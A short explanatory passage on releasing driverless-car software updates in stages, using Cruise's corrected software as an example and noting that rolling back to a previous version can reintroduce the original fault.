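Releasing an update in stages limits the harm from faults that testing misses. Cruise installed its corrected software first in cars with safety drivers, and had to repair its driverless cars before they returned to service. A developer can next install an update in a small part of its driverless fleet and keep the previous version ready. Going back to that version is not always safe, because it still contains the fault that prompted the update. For a fault like the one in Cruise's cars, the company may have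 to keep its cars off the road until it has tested a correction.
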